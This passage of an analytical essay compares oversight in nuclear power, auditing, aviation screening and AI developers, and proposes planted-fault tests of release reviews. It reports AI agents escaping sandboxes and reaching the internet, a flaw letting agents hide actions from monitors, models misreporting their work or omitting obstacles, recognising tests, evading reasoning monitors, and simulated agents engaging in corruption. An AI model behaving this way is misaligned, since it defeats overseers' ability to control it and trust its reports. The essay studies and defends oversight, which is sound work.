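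A good argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and that a commander needs to know whether a system will work. That argument would justify buying from someone else, but the designation also affects contractors. Another supplier considering similar limits now has to expect to lose more than its own contract.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" also makes the law the only limit on use. If the rules on surveillance were written before software could read millions of messages cheaply, they are out of date, and a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks on uses that legislators never considered. Where the designation applies, the Pentagon has removed both the product and that check. Anthropic can still set limits for its other customers.

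### Europe's delay and its new powers

The EU's AI Act reserves some of its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers. Among other things, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and override their output. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most of these uses, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

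When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed their deadline, and without those standards companies cannot easily prove that they comply. Industry had also lobbied hard for a postponement. By Carpenter and Moss's criteria, the lobbying alone doesn't make the delay capture, because a conscientious regulator facing the same missing standards might have chosen a delay too. Such a regulator might also have chosen a shorter delay, or started the duties on time and held back fines for the first year.

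The Omnibus only delayed these duties, but part of the effect could be permanent. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private company that starts selling a recruitment tool in early 2027 may therefore never have to meet the duties, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the first day. Public authorities benefit less, because the systems they use must comply by 2030 in any case.

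The same law also bans AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate content without the consent of the person shown, from December 2026. The Omnibus did not delay enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers had already been subject to these rules for a year, but the Commission could not fine them during that time. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

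This is layering in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, and it gives the Commission the power to act against a developer that doesn't cooperate, which the American centre has never had. Using that power will create political problems for the Commission, since most of the leading developers are American. The US government has told its testing centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, so the centre's officials, who know these models best, may argue against the Commission's first serious order.

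## When does oversight hold or recover?

Oversight can also strengthen or hold steady. The European Commission gained its new powers over AI developers the same summer the EU postponed other duties. Outside AI, some organisations have kept strict checks working for decades while doing dangerous work quickly. These organisations are the main evidence against the idea that oversight normally erodes.

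### The lost tool

In the 1980s three researchers at Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied American aircraft carriers, the national air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They called these "high-reliability organisations" because each ran hazardous technology for years with very few serious accidents. In *Some Characteristics of High-Reliability Organizations* (1990), Roberts suggested counting how often an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and classing it as high-reliability if the count is in the tens of thousands.

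That is a demanding test because 10,000 operations without a catastrophe rule out risks above about 0.03% per operation, by the method used above for the shuttle. NASA's 24 safe launches ruled out only risks above 12% per launch.

On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. In one well-known case, a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony on deck. Everyone on board saw that admitting a mistake did him no harm, even though it had disrupted the whole ship.

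In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld (1999) attribute high reliability in organisations to five shared habits. Staff treat small errors as symptoms of larger problems, distrust simple explanations and watch current operations closely. They also prepare to recover from errors they failed to prevent, and in an emergency they let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank.

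### Luck and favourable conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people manage them. Their parts interact unexpectedly, and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to work out what is happening. Handling unexpected interactions requires people on the spot who can use their own judgement, while handling fast-spreading trouble requires central control and drilled responses. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well.

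The Berkeley group replied that carriers do both, following rank in routine work and expertise when the pace picks up. This is a good answer for carriers but less convincing for reactors, because a deck crew can see most of what is happening and learns within seconds whether a landing went wrong.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied a harder case, the US military's control of nuclear weapons. He found many near misses in the military's records, even though the United States had never started a nuclear war by accident and so appeared very reliable. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the base fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped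 them on the runway.

The danger in this case came from a safety device. Sagan concluded that extra safeguards can create new ways to fail, that fear of blame keeps organisations from learning, and that the clean record was partly due to luck.

Vaughan and the Berkeley group also chose their cases by outcome, Vaughan starting from a disaster and the Berkeley group from good records. Neither had a proper comparison group, so organisations that failed may have had the same five habits. Carriers had favourable conditions too, including constant training and a task that crews repeat thousands of times.

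Other parts of the same navy did much worse. In 2017 two American destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors. The Government Accountability Office reported that year, in *Navy Readiness*, that 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based there had expired, more than five times the share it had found about two years earlier. The ships spent so much time at sea that their crews had little time for training. Both measurements used the same standard, so the increase is evidence of erosion. It also suggests that reliability on flight decks does not spread to the rest of a fleet.

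### Hostages of each other

Oversight can get stronger after a failure, as it did in nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, usually about every two years, and the teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. INPO grades the plants and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives, but not with the public.

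Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies put up with this. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them, so a badly run plant was a threat even to well-run plants in other states. The companies' insurer also took INPO's grades into account. And because most were regional monopolies at the time, they could share what they learned without helping a competitor.

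Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top two executives left. The plant stayed closed for two years, until the regulator agreed to a restart. The owner acted on the problem INPO had raised only once the regulator could keep the plant shut.

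The lack of another meltdown at an American plant is weaker evidence than it seems. The plants have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979, which rules out only risks above about 0.07% per reactor each year. Across more than 90 reactors, a risk of 0.07% would mean a meltdown about every 16 years. Smaller events are more informative. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years.

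Commercial pressure increased later, when states opened their electricity markets to competition and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors after the sales with how it changed at reactors that were not sold. It found little evidence that safety got worse at the sold reactors, and on some measures it improved. The study is among the best evidence that oversight can hold under commercial pressure, though it can't separate INPO's effect from the regulator's, because both covered every plant.

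Even this double system missed severe damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The regulator had let the owner postpone an inspection, and its own inspector general found that it did so in large part to spare the company expense.

### Inspecting the auditors

American accountants had peer inspection too, and it failed. Large audit firms reviewed each other's work. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte. Audit firms had less reason than nuclear operators to be strict with each other, because they could gain from a rival's failure. When Andersen collapsed later that year, its rivals took over its clients.

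Congress replaced these reviews with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It picks the audits it examines and can fine firms or ban them. Most of its money comes from fees on listed companies, so a firm cannot choose its inspector or withhold payment.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), could inspect only some of these auditors because some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and had clients whose profits showed fewer signs of manipulation.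 However, countries that admit inspectors may also differ in other ways that affect these results.

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that audit firms gave more failing opinions on clients' controls after inspectors reported more faults in the firms' work. The clients that received these opinions did have errors in their accounts. Auditors who had only become stricter would have failed sound clients too, so this comes close to showing that the firms' detection rate improved.

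Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied the effect of a new inspection regime for auditors by comparing auditors and clients for whom inspections began at different times. Share prices reacted more strongly to a company's profit announcements once its auditor came under the regime, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more, although their trust is an indirect measure of quality.

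Part of the improvement may have come from firms leaving. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the reform. These firms had followed the new rules less closely than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a warning from the next auditor.

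The board's figures don't show how much audits improved. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so these figures only show how often they objected to the audits they picked. A rise could mean that audits got worse or that inspectors became stricter.

Public inspection also needs protection. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and went back over some of that work before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted, as part of a large budget bill, to abolish the board and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan failed in the Senate on procedural grounds.

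### Four stops in one year

Leading AI companies stopped or held back their own work at least four times in 2026.

| Stop | Trigger | Length | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks, April | Flawed tasks that its own checks had flagged | About a month | Repaired tasks returned to training |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Two weeks | The largest planned run was still on hold at the announcement |
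| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | An agent in training reached the internet | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, announced 28 September | Internal tests | Never released | A successor came out in November |

The companies made all four decisions themselves. The August pause was partial. It covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued.

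One of the two triggers in August did not depend on publicity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company planned to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that threshold for hacking. Since the attack on Hugging Face had already happened by then, nobody can tell whether the rule alone would have been enough.

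Along with the pause, OpenAI announced a stopping rule. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. In the September incident, the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was in the highest category, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two hours. They then stopped far more than that one run.

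OpenAI used the September pause to have its own agents try to break out. According to its statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and the company repaired the weaknesses. This response was better than the one in early July, when OpenAI fixed the immediate security problem and resumed its tests days before the attack. But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough, whereas Peach Bottom needed the regulator's consent to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according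 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What a stop after an incident proves

After a public incident, even a company with weak oversight has many reasons to stop, because customers, courts and legislators are watching and carrying on would look reckless. Suppose a company with working oversight would pause after such an incident 90% of the time, and one with badly eroded oversight 70% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise the probability of working oversight from 50% to only 56% after seeing a pause.

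Suppose that, with no incident and nobody watching, the first company would stop over an internal warning half the time and the second only 5% of the time. The same observer should then go from 50% to 91%. The numbers are invented, but the gap will be large whenever publicity pushes both kinds of company towards the same decision.

Anthropic's freeze in April comes closest to a quiet stop, because it came before the company's incidents were public. But it was only partial, and outsiders know of it from the account Anthropic gave months later. Companies may have made other quiet stops that they never disclosed, so the public record probably contains too few of the most informative cases.

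OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra falls in between. Nobody has linked the model to a public incident, but OpenAI's own tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, including inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI was also under outside pressure. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June (Digital Trends, *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*). OpenAI also hoped to reuse the underlying model, so it did not lose the whole investment.

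Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That resembles one of the two faults that had held back GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder this time, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard for release. Scores for all three models on the same test would settle the question.

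The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests are becoming more misleading, similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. If so, the detection rate could fall even if OpenAI's staff work as carefully as before.

OpenAI now presents such stops as normal practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group and the foundation's committee "may" examine these decisions, which leaves open how often they will. OpenAI has also put more people on the problem. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment, which is a measure of effort rather than results, grew by 77%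 between January and September, and faster after the July attack.

The new monitoring will be harder to sustain than a two-week pause because it continues every day, using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. After a quiet year, someone will propose cutting it. NASA's reforms after the Challenger accident weakened in much the same way before the Columbia accident.

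### The conditions that recur

| Condition | Where it appears | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider whom the reviewer did not choose rechecks the work | Gujarat's reformed audits; audit firms after 2002 | A randomised experiment, though on a whole package of changes, and studies with comparison groups |
| An authority can keep the activity stopped | Peach Bottom | Comparison of cases alone |
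| One company's failure threatens the others | Nuclear operators, but not audit firms | Comparison of cases alone |
| People who report a problem do not suffer for it | Aircraft carriers | Comparison of cases alone |
| Small failures are frequent and visible | Carrier landings; reactor shutdowns | Laboratory experiments for individual searchers; comparison alone for organisations |

AI companies partly depend on each other's safety. A disaster at one could bring restrictions on the rest, and a hearing on rogue agents concerns all of them. But unlike most nuclear operators in 1979, they also compete for the same customers, so each can gain when a rival stops.

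Common limits would reduce that gain, but they need a common measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own figures even though doing so helps competitors. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only the first phase of training, and that differences in data and in how models split up text make companies' scores hard to compare.

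Small failures are common. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. We can learn little from the total alone, because it grows as OpenAI searches more of its records. A rate of incidents per million hours of agent activity, with a fixed definition of an incident and outside checks on the count, could be as useful for AI companies as the count of emergency shutdowns was for reactors.

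## Can planted cases and simulations show whether oversight works?

A count of incidents has the same weakness as an objection rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. Someone who plants a fault among the real cases knows the right answer and can score each response as a catch or a miss. In the formula for the objection rate, *p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*, the prevalence *p* is normally unknown. Among planted faults *p* is 1, so the second term disappears and the share that reviewers object to is the detection rate *d*. Planted sound cases, for which *p* is 0, measure the false alarm rate *f* in the same way. Planted cases work even where nobody can establish the truth about the real ones, whereas the back-checks in Gujarat supplied a right answer only because engineers could measure the same factory again.

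A result from planted faults applies to real faults only if both are about as hard to find and reviewers treat them alike. Airports have been trying to meet these two conditions for decades.

### Imaginary guns in real luggage

Threat image projection is software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the weapon learns immediately that it was not real. Many countries require the system. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

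Published hit rates are mostly between 80% and 90%. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found a hit rate of 88% at one European airport and then asked 51 of its screeners to judge 600 of the images. The screeners judged about 34% of them unrealistic. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray but only 8% for images of a bag. In some of the unrealistic images, the software had placed the weapon so that it seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a scene no attacker would create, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

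Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. The effect of these images alone is limited, though, because even if screeners caught all of them, they still caught about 82% of the realistic ones (54 of the 66 in every 100 images). A bigger doubt is whether even the realistic images are as hard to find as a carefully hidden bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate is better for comparing screeners than for measuring their absolute performance, and they note that screeners who do well on projected images also do well in certification tests. For the same reason, the hit rate is better suited to comparisons over time, as long as the airport keeps the same software and images.

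Planting faults also changes how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. Planting 50 extra displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, made the students better at finding Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms. In a second experiment, people looked for two different letters and improved more on the one that appeared more often in the planted displays. A later experiment suggested that the planted displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback was not essential.

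This is good for safety but complicates measurement. An organisation that plants faults for only one month will measure its workforce when it is more alert than during the rest of the year. It can avoid this problem by planting faults all year. The second experiment also suggests that airport screeners tested mostly with planted guns will get better at finding guns but not much better at finding bombs.

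### Undercover at the checkpoint

Projected images test only the person at the X-ray screen. A covert test, in which someone carries a mock weapon through the checkpoint, also tests the equipment, the procedures and the pat-down. *Aviation Security* (1987), a report by the Government Accountability Office, gives the results of 2,419 covert tests that the FAA ran at major American airports. Screeners caught the object in 1,923 of them, or 80%, with regional rates from 34% to 99%. In the same type of test in 1978, they caught 87%. This is fairly good evidence that screening got worse, provided the objects were equally hard to find in both years.

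More recent results look far worse. In 2015, undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 tests, ABC News reported, citing officials briefed on the tests. Screeners missed a fake explosive taped to one tester's back even after he set off an alarm. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%, citing an unnamed source.

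Screeners caught 80% of weapons in the 1987 tests and 4% in the 2015 tests, but these rates are not comparable. The FAA's testers used standard objects such as guns, while the later teams were trying to beat the system. The apparent improvement between 2015 and 2017 is also unreliable, because the reports are classified and nobody has published the number of tests in 2017. With only 70 tests in 2015, the true catch rate that year could have been anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

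Test results also depend on who runs the test. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, had headquarters staff and the airports' own staff carry out the same test scenarios. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared their results from more than 15,000 tests. In each of three half-year periods, checkpoint screeners caught less when headquarters ran the test, and the gap was larger than TSA's own standard allowed.

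Screeners passed every locally run test that GAO watched, but failed many of those run by headquarters. GAO saw likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because officials always used the same bag.

A separate TSA inspection office took more care. It chose airports at random and told the local director only just before it started. It tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word of a test spreads. It discarded results from officers who had seen the same test item before, and it set the rules for discarding results in advance so that nobody could later drop inconvenient ones.

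Planted-case testing can therefore weaken in the same way as the oversight it is meant to check. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that TSA had found one of its earlier covert testing programmes unreliable, with pass rates that were probably too high. Airports had also submitted incomplete data from projected images every year from 2009 to 2014.

Finding a weakness doesn't repair it either. The DHS inspector general told Congress that the failures of 2015 had not surprised TSA, whose own tests had given similar results (Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*). In 2008 GAO had found that TSA's national tests did not systematically record why screeners failed. In 2015 TSA set up a process for fixing weaknesses, and the inspection office submitted nine weaknesses, three of them about screening. By September 2018 TSA had closed one of the nine. Three of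 the others had waited between four and seven months for someone to take charge, although TSA had taken interim steps on some.

### A test for a release review

An AI developer could test the review that decides whether a model is ready for release. An outside custodian, such as a third-party evaluator, would prepare the planted faults and keep the only list of them. Good faults resemble past failures. One might be an evaluation that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, as some of Anthropic's did in 2024. Others might be a transcript in which an agent exceeds its permissions but the automated grader passes it, or a summary that omits the worst runs. Before using a fault, the custodian should confirm that an independent expert can find it in the time reviewers normally have. If the expert can't, a miss is weak evidence of how careful the reviewers are.

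Staff should know that plants exist but not when to expect them. The custodian would draw the dates, the files and the reviewers at random. Random placement prevents anyone from saving the easy faults for a busy week, and it lets the custodian measure how pressure affects reviewers. If reviewers catch 70% of plants in ordinary weeks and 40% in the two weeks before a launch, the difficulty of the faults is unlikely to explain the gap.

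Each plant needs three separate scores. A reviewer detects the fault by noting it in a private log before the review meeting, raises it by sending a written objection to the person who decides, and that person upholds it by ordering a delay or a repair. The objection must identify the planted fault, because otherwise a reviewer who complained about everything would score perfectly. Suppose a year of testing gives these results:

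| Step | Plants that passed it | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | |
| Detected | 160 | 80% |
| Raised | 120 | 75% |
| Upheld | 48 | 40% |

A test that ended at detection would show a success rate of 80%, even though the mechanism corrected only 24% of the faults. Projected images test only detection. That may be enough at an airport, because a screener who sees a gun has little reason to keep quiet. In a company, the pressure often comes after someone has noticed the problem. Boeing employees knew about the alarming simulator result and did not pass it on, and Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch but their own managers overruled them.

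The custodian has to reveal each plant after the decision-maker responds and before anyone acts on the answer. Otherwise the test could delay a sound product, or false data could stay in a real safety file. Keeping a private log may also affect what reviewers report, because someone who has written down a concern may feel more obliged to raise it. To check for this, the custodian could ask only a random half of reviewers to keep a log and see whether the other half raises fewer objections.

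A developer releases only a few major models a year, so tests of the final release decision will always be rare. Most planted cases would have to go into the many smaller decisions that feed into it, such as whether to accept a flagged training task or pass an evaluation transcript. Someone can uphold or dismiss an objection in these decisions too, though usually at a lower level.

### How many plants are enough?

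A few planted cases show very little about how well oversight works. If reviewers catch eight out of ten, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

The testers in Anthropic's study caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late. Suppose a company wants to know whether its own reviewers have declined by that much between one year and the next. It wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 17% to 5% if it happens (the power). With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two rates and *p̄* for their average, the number of plants it needs in each period is

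*n* = [1.96 · √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The numerator is about 1.52 and the denominator is 0.0144, which gives 106 planted cases per period. Detecting a smaller decline requires far more planted cases.

| Fall in the detection rate | Plants needed in each period |
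|---|---|
| From 17% to 5% | 106 |
| From 80% to 60% | 82 |
| From 80% to 70% | 294 |
| From 80% to 75% | 1,094 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many plants. These figures also assume that the plants are independent. A hundred plants spread over four reviewers mostly measure those four people, so if one of them leaves, the rate may change even if oversight has not eroded.

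Comparing two fixed periods is slow, because a decline that starts in January may not become apparent until the next annual comparison. A cumulative-sum chart, which statisticians developed in the 1950s to monitor factory production, updates a score after every case. To watch for a fall in detection from 80% to 60%:

- Start at zero and add 0.69 for every miss.
- Subtract 0.29 for every catch, but never let the score go below zero.
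- Raise the alarm when the score reaches 3.

The step sizes reflect how strongly each outcome suggests a decline. A miss is twice as likely at 60% detection as at 80% (40% against 20%), so its step is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. A catch is only three quarters as likely (60% against 80%), so its step is the natural logarithm of 0.75, or −0.29. A run of consecutive misses triggers the alarm at the fifth miss.

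While detection stays at 80%, catches lower the score more in total than misses raise it, so it keeps returning to zero. Once detection has fallen to 60%, the score rises by about 0.1 per case on average (0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29), a rate that would take it from 0 to 3 in roughly 30 cases. The average wait is somewhat shorter because the score can't go below zero. I estimate one false alarm every 250 to 300 cases. With one planted case per working day, a real decline would take about six weeks to notice, and there would be about one false alarm a year. Raising the threshold to 4 would cut false alarms by more than half and add about ten cases to the wait.

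The chart works equally well for objections raised or upheld, with step sizes to match, but fewer planted cases reach those stages. In the example above, only 120 of 200 reached the person who decides. A chart of that person's decisions would gather data more slowly, even though the pressure may be greatest on those decisions.

### Objections from the people under test

Reviewers may learn to recognise plants, as American screeners recognised the test bag. A custodian can check for this by giving some reviewers equal numbers of planted and real faults and asking them which are which. If they do much better than chance, the plants need to look more like real faults. Building new plants from recent real faults helps, as does changing who builds them.

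Reviewers may also get good at the test instead of the job. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, argues that this happens to every measure used to judge AI systems and their developers. It gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. The paper recommends using several measures at once, having independent reviewers check whether each still measures what it should, and letting benchmarks expire unless someone revalidates them.

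All three suggestions suit planted cases. A custodian could retire each type of fault after a few uses and always keep one type in reserve. If reviewers catch 90% of the familiar types and 40% of the new one, the 40% is the better guide to how they will handle the next unfamiliar fault in real work. The airport tests leaked for ordinary reasons, such as a reused bag, and the inspection office showed that care can prevent much of this leakage. Gasser and colleagues consider the decay of measures inevitable, and they may be right in the long run.

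Staff may also resent being deceived, with good reason if managers use the results to punish individuals. To limit this, a company can announce the programme in advance and report results for teams instead of people. It can also show reviewers afterwards what they missed, as TSA's headquarters testers did after each test that GAO watched. A reviewer who knows about the planted cases may dismiss a real alarm as another test, so everyone must treat each fault as real until the custodian says otherwise.

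The hardest criticism to answer is that no planted case reproduces the stakes of a billion-dollar launch. A manager who upholds an objection that causes a two-day delay might not uphold one that would cost a quarter's revenue. Custodians can vary the stakes within limits and see how managers' decisions change. If managers uphold 90% of objections that cause a day's delay, 70% of those that cause a week's delay and 45% of those that cause a month's delay, it would be unwise to expect them to uphold more than 45% when a launch is at risk. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because people who won't accept a small delay are unlikely to accept a large one.

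### Rehearsing a stop

Because everyone in a rehearsal knows the emergency is invented, a rehearsal can't measure vigilance or courage. It can show whether the people on duty know who has the authority to stop a system, whether they can reach that person at night, and whether the system stops on command. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms is easy to rehearse. A few timed drills might have shown whether the slow stop in September came from unclear authority, slow diagnosis or a technical problem.

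The organisers of a rehearsal can also protect themselves from an unwelcome result. In Millennium Challenge, an American military war game held in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side and sank much of the American fleet in an opening surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command in protest. They had reason to continue because thousands of people were waiting to practise other things. But the official success that followed was little evidence of whether the fleet could have survived. A company that rehearses a stop should let someone outside the team write the scenario, and should publish or at least record the first result before changing the rules.

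### Governments made of language models

Researchers can also simulate an entire institution with AI agents. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave each agent a role, such as the Treasury, the Federal Reserve or Parliament, with its own goals and powers. The agents took turns sending messages and taking actions. A separate program, the game master, delivered the messages and determined the consequences of the actions, but didn't introduce any corruption itself.

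The researchers compared three authority structures. The first, labelled "communist", had 21 agents and concentrated power in a central executive. The second, labelled "socialist", had 23 agents and included an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a planning commission. The third had 28 agents and separate branches, modelled on the American federal system. The structures are stylised, and the researchers warn against reading them as comparisons of real countries. They tested each of six language models in all three structures, with 8 to 12 runs for each combination of model and structure.

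Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the transcripts, which the researchers had cut into 28,112 segments. It looked for 14 kinds of abuse, from bribery to blocking an audit, and scored how serious each was and how confident it was in that judgment. A run counted as a governance failure if even one segment scored above set thresholds.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
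| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8b | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2b | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4b | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9b | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure matters more than the model, at least among models that don't fail nearly every time. Across all six models, however, failure rates varied more between models (43% to 100%, averaged over the three structures) than between structures (68% to 89%, averaged over the six models). They suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm any structure, but the Qwen models that always failed are small, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, failed least often.

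The samples are also tiny. Claude's 10% is one run in ten, and the true rate could be from 0.3% to 44.5%. Its 80% under the federal structure could be as low as 44.4%. The difference between those two rates is probably real, but most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

To check the judge, at least three people rated each of 200 randomly chosen segments without seeing its verdict. When the judge reported corruption, the human majority agreed 82% of the time, and the judge flagged 74% of the segments that the humans considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are, if anything, slightly too low. That may be right for segments, but it doesn't follow for runs, because an average run had about 156 segments and one false flag is enough to fail it. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean segment in 200, more than half of clean runs would count as failures.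 The actual error may be smaller, because the thresholds for failure are stricter than the simple verdict that people checked. Still, a structure with more agents may produce longer transcripts and so more chances of a flag, and the researchers acknowledge that run length can influence the result.

The paper also claims that light safeguards reduce the risk in some settings. One safeguard was a short charter that banned bribes and collusion and required agents to disclose conflicts of interest. But the paper's table of planned comparisons lists the runs with and without the charter as not yet done, so this claim needs more evidence.

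### From simulated officials to real ones

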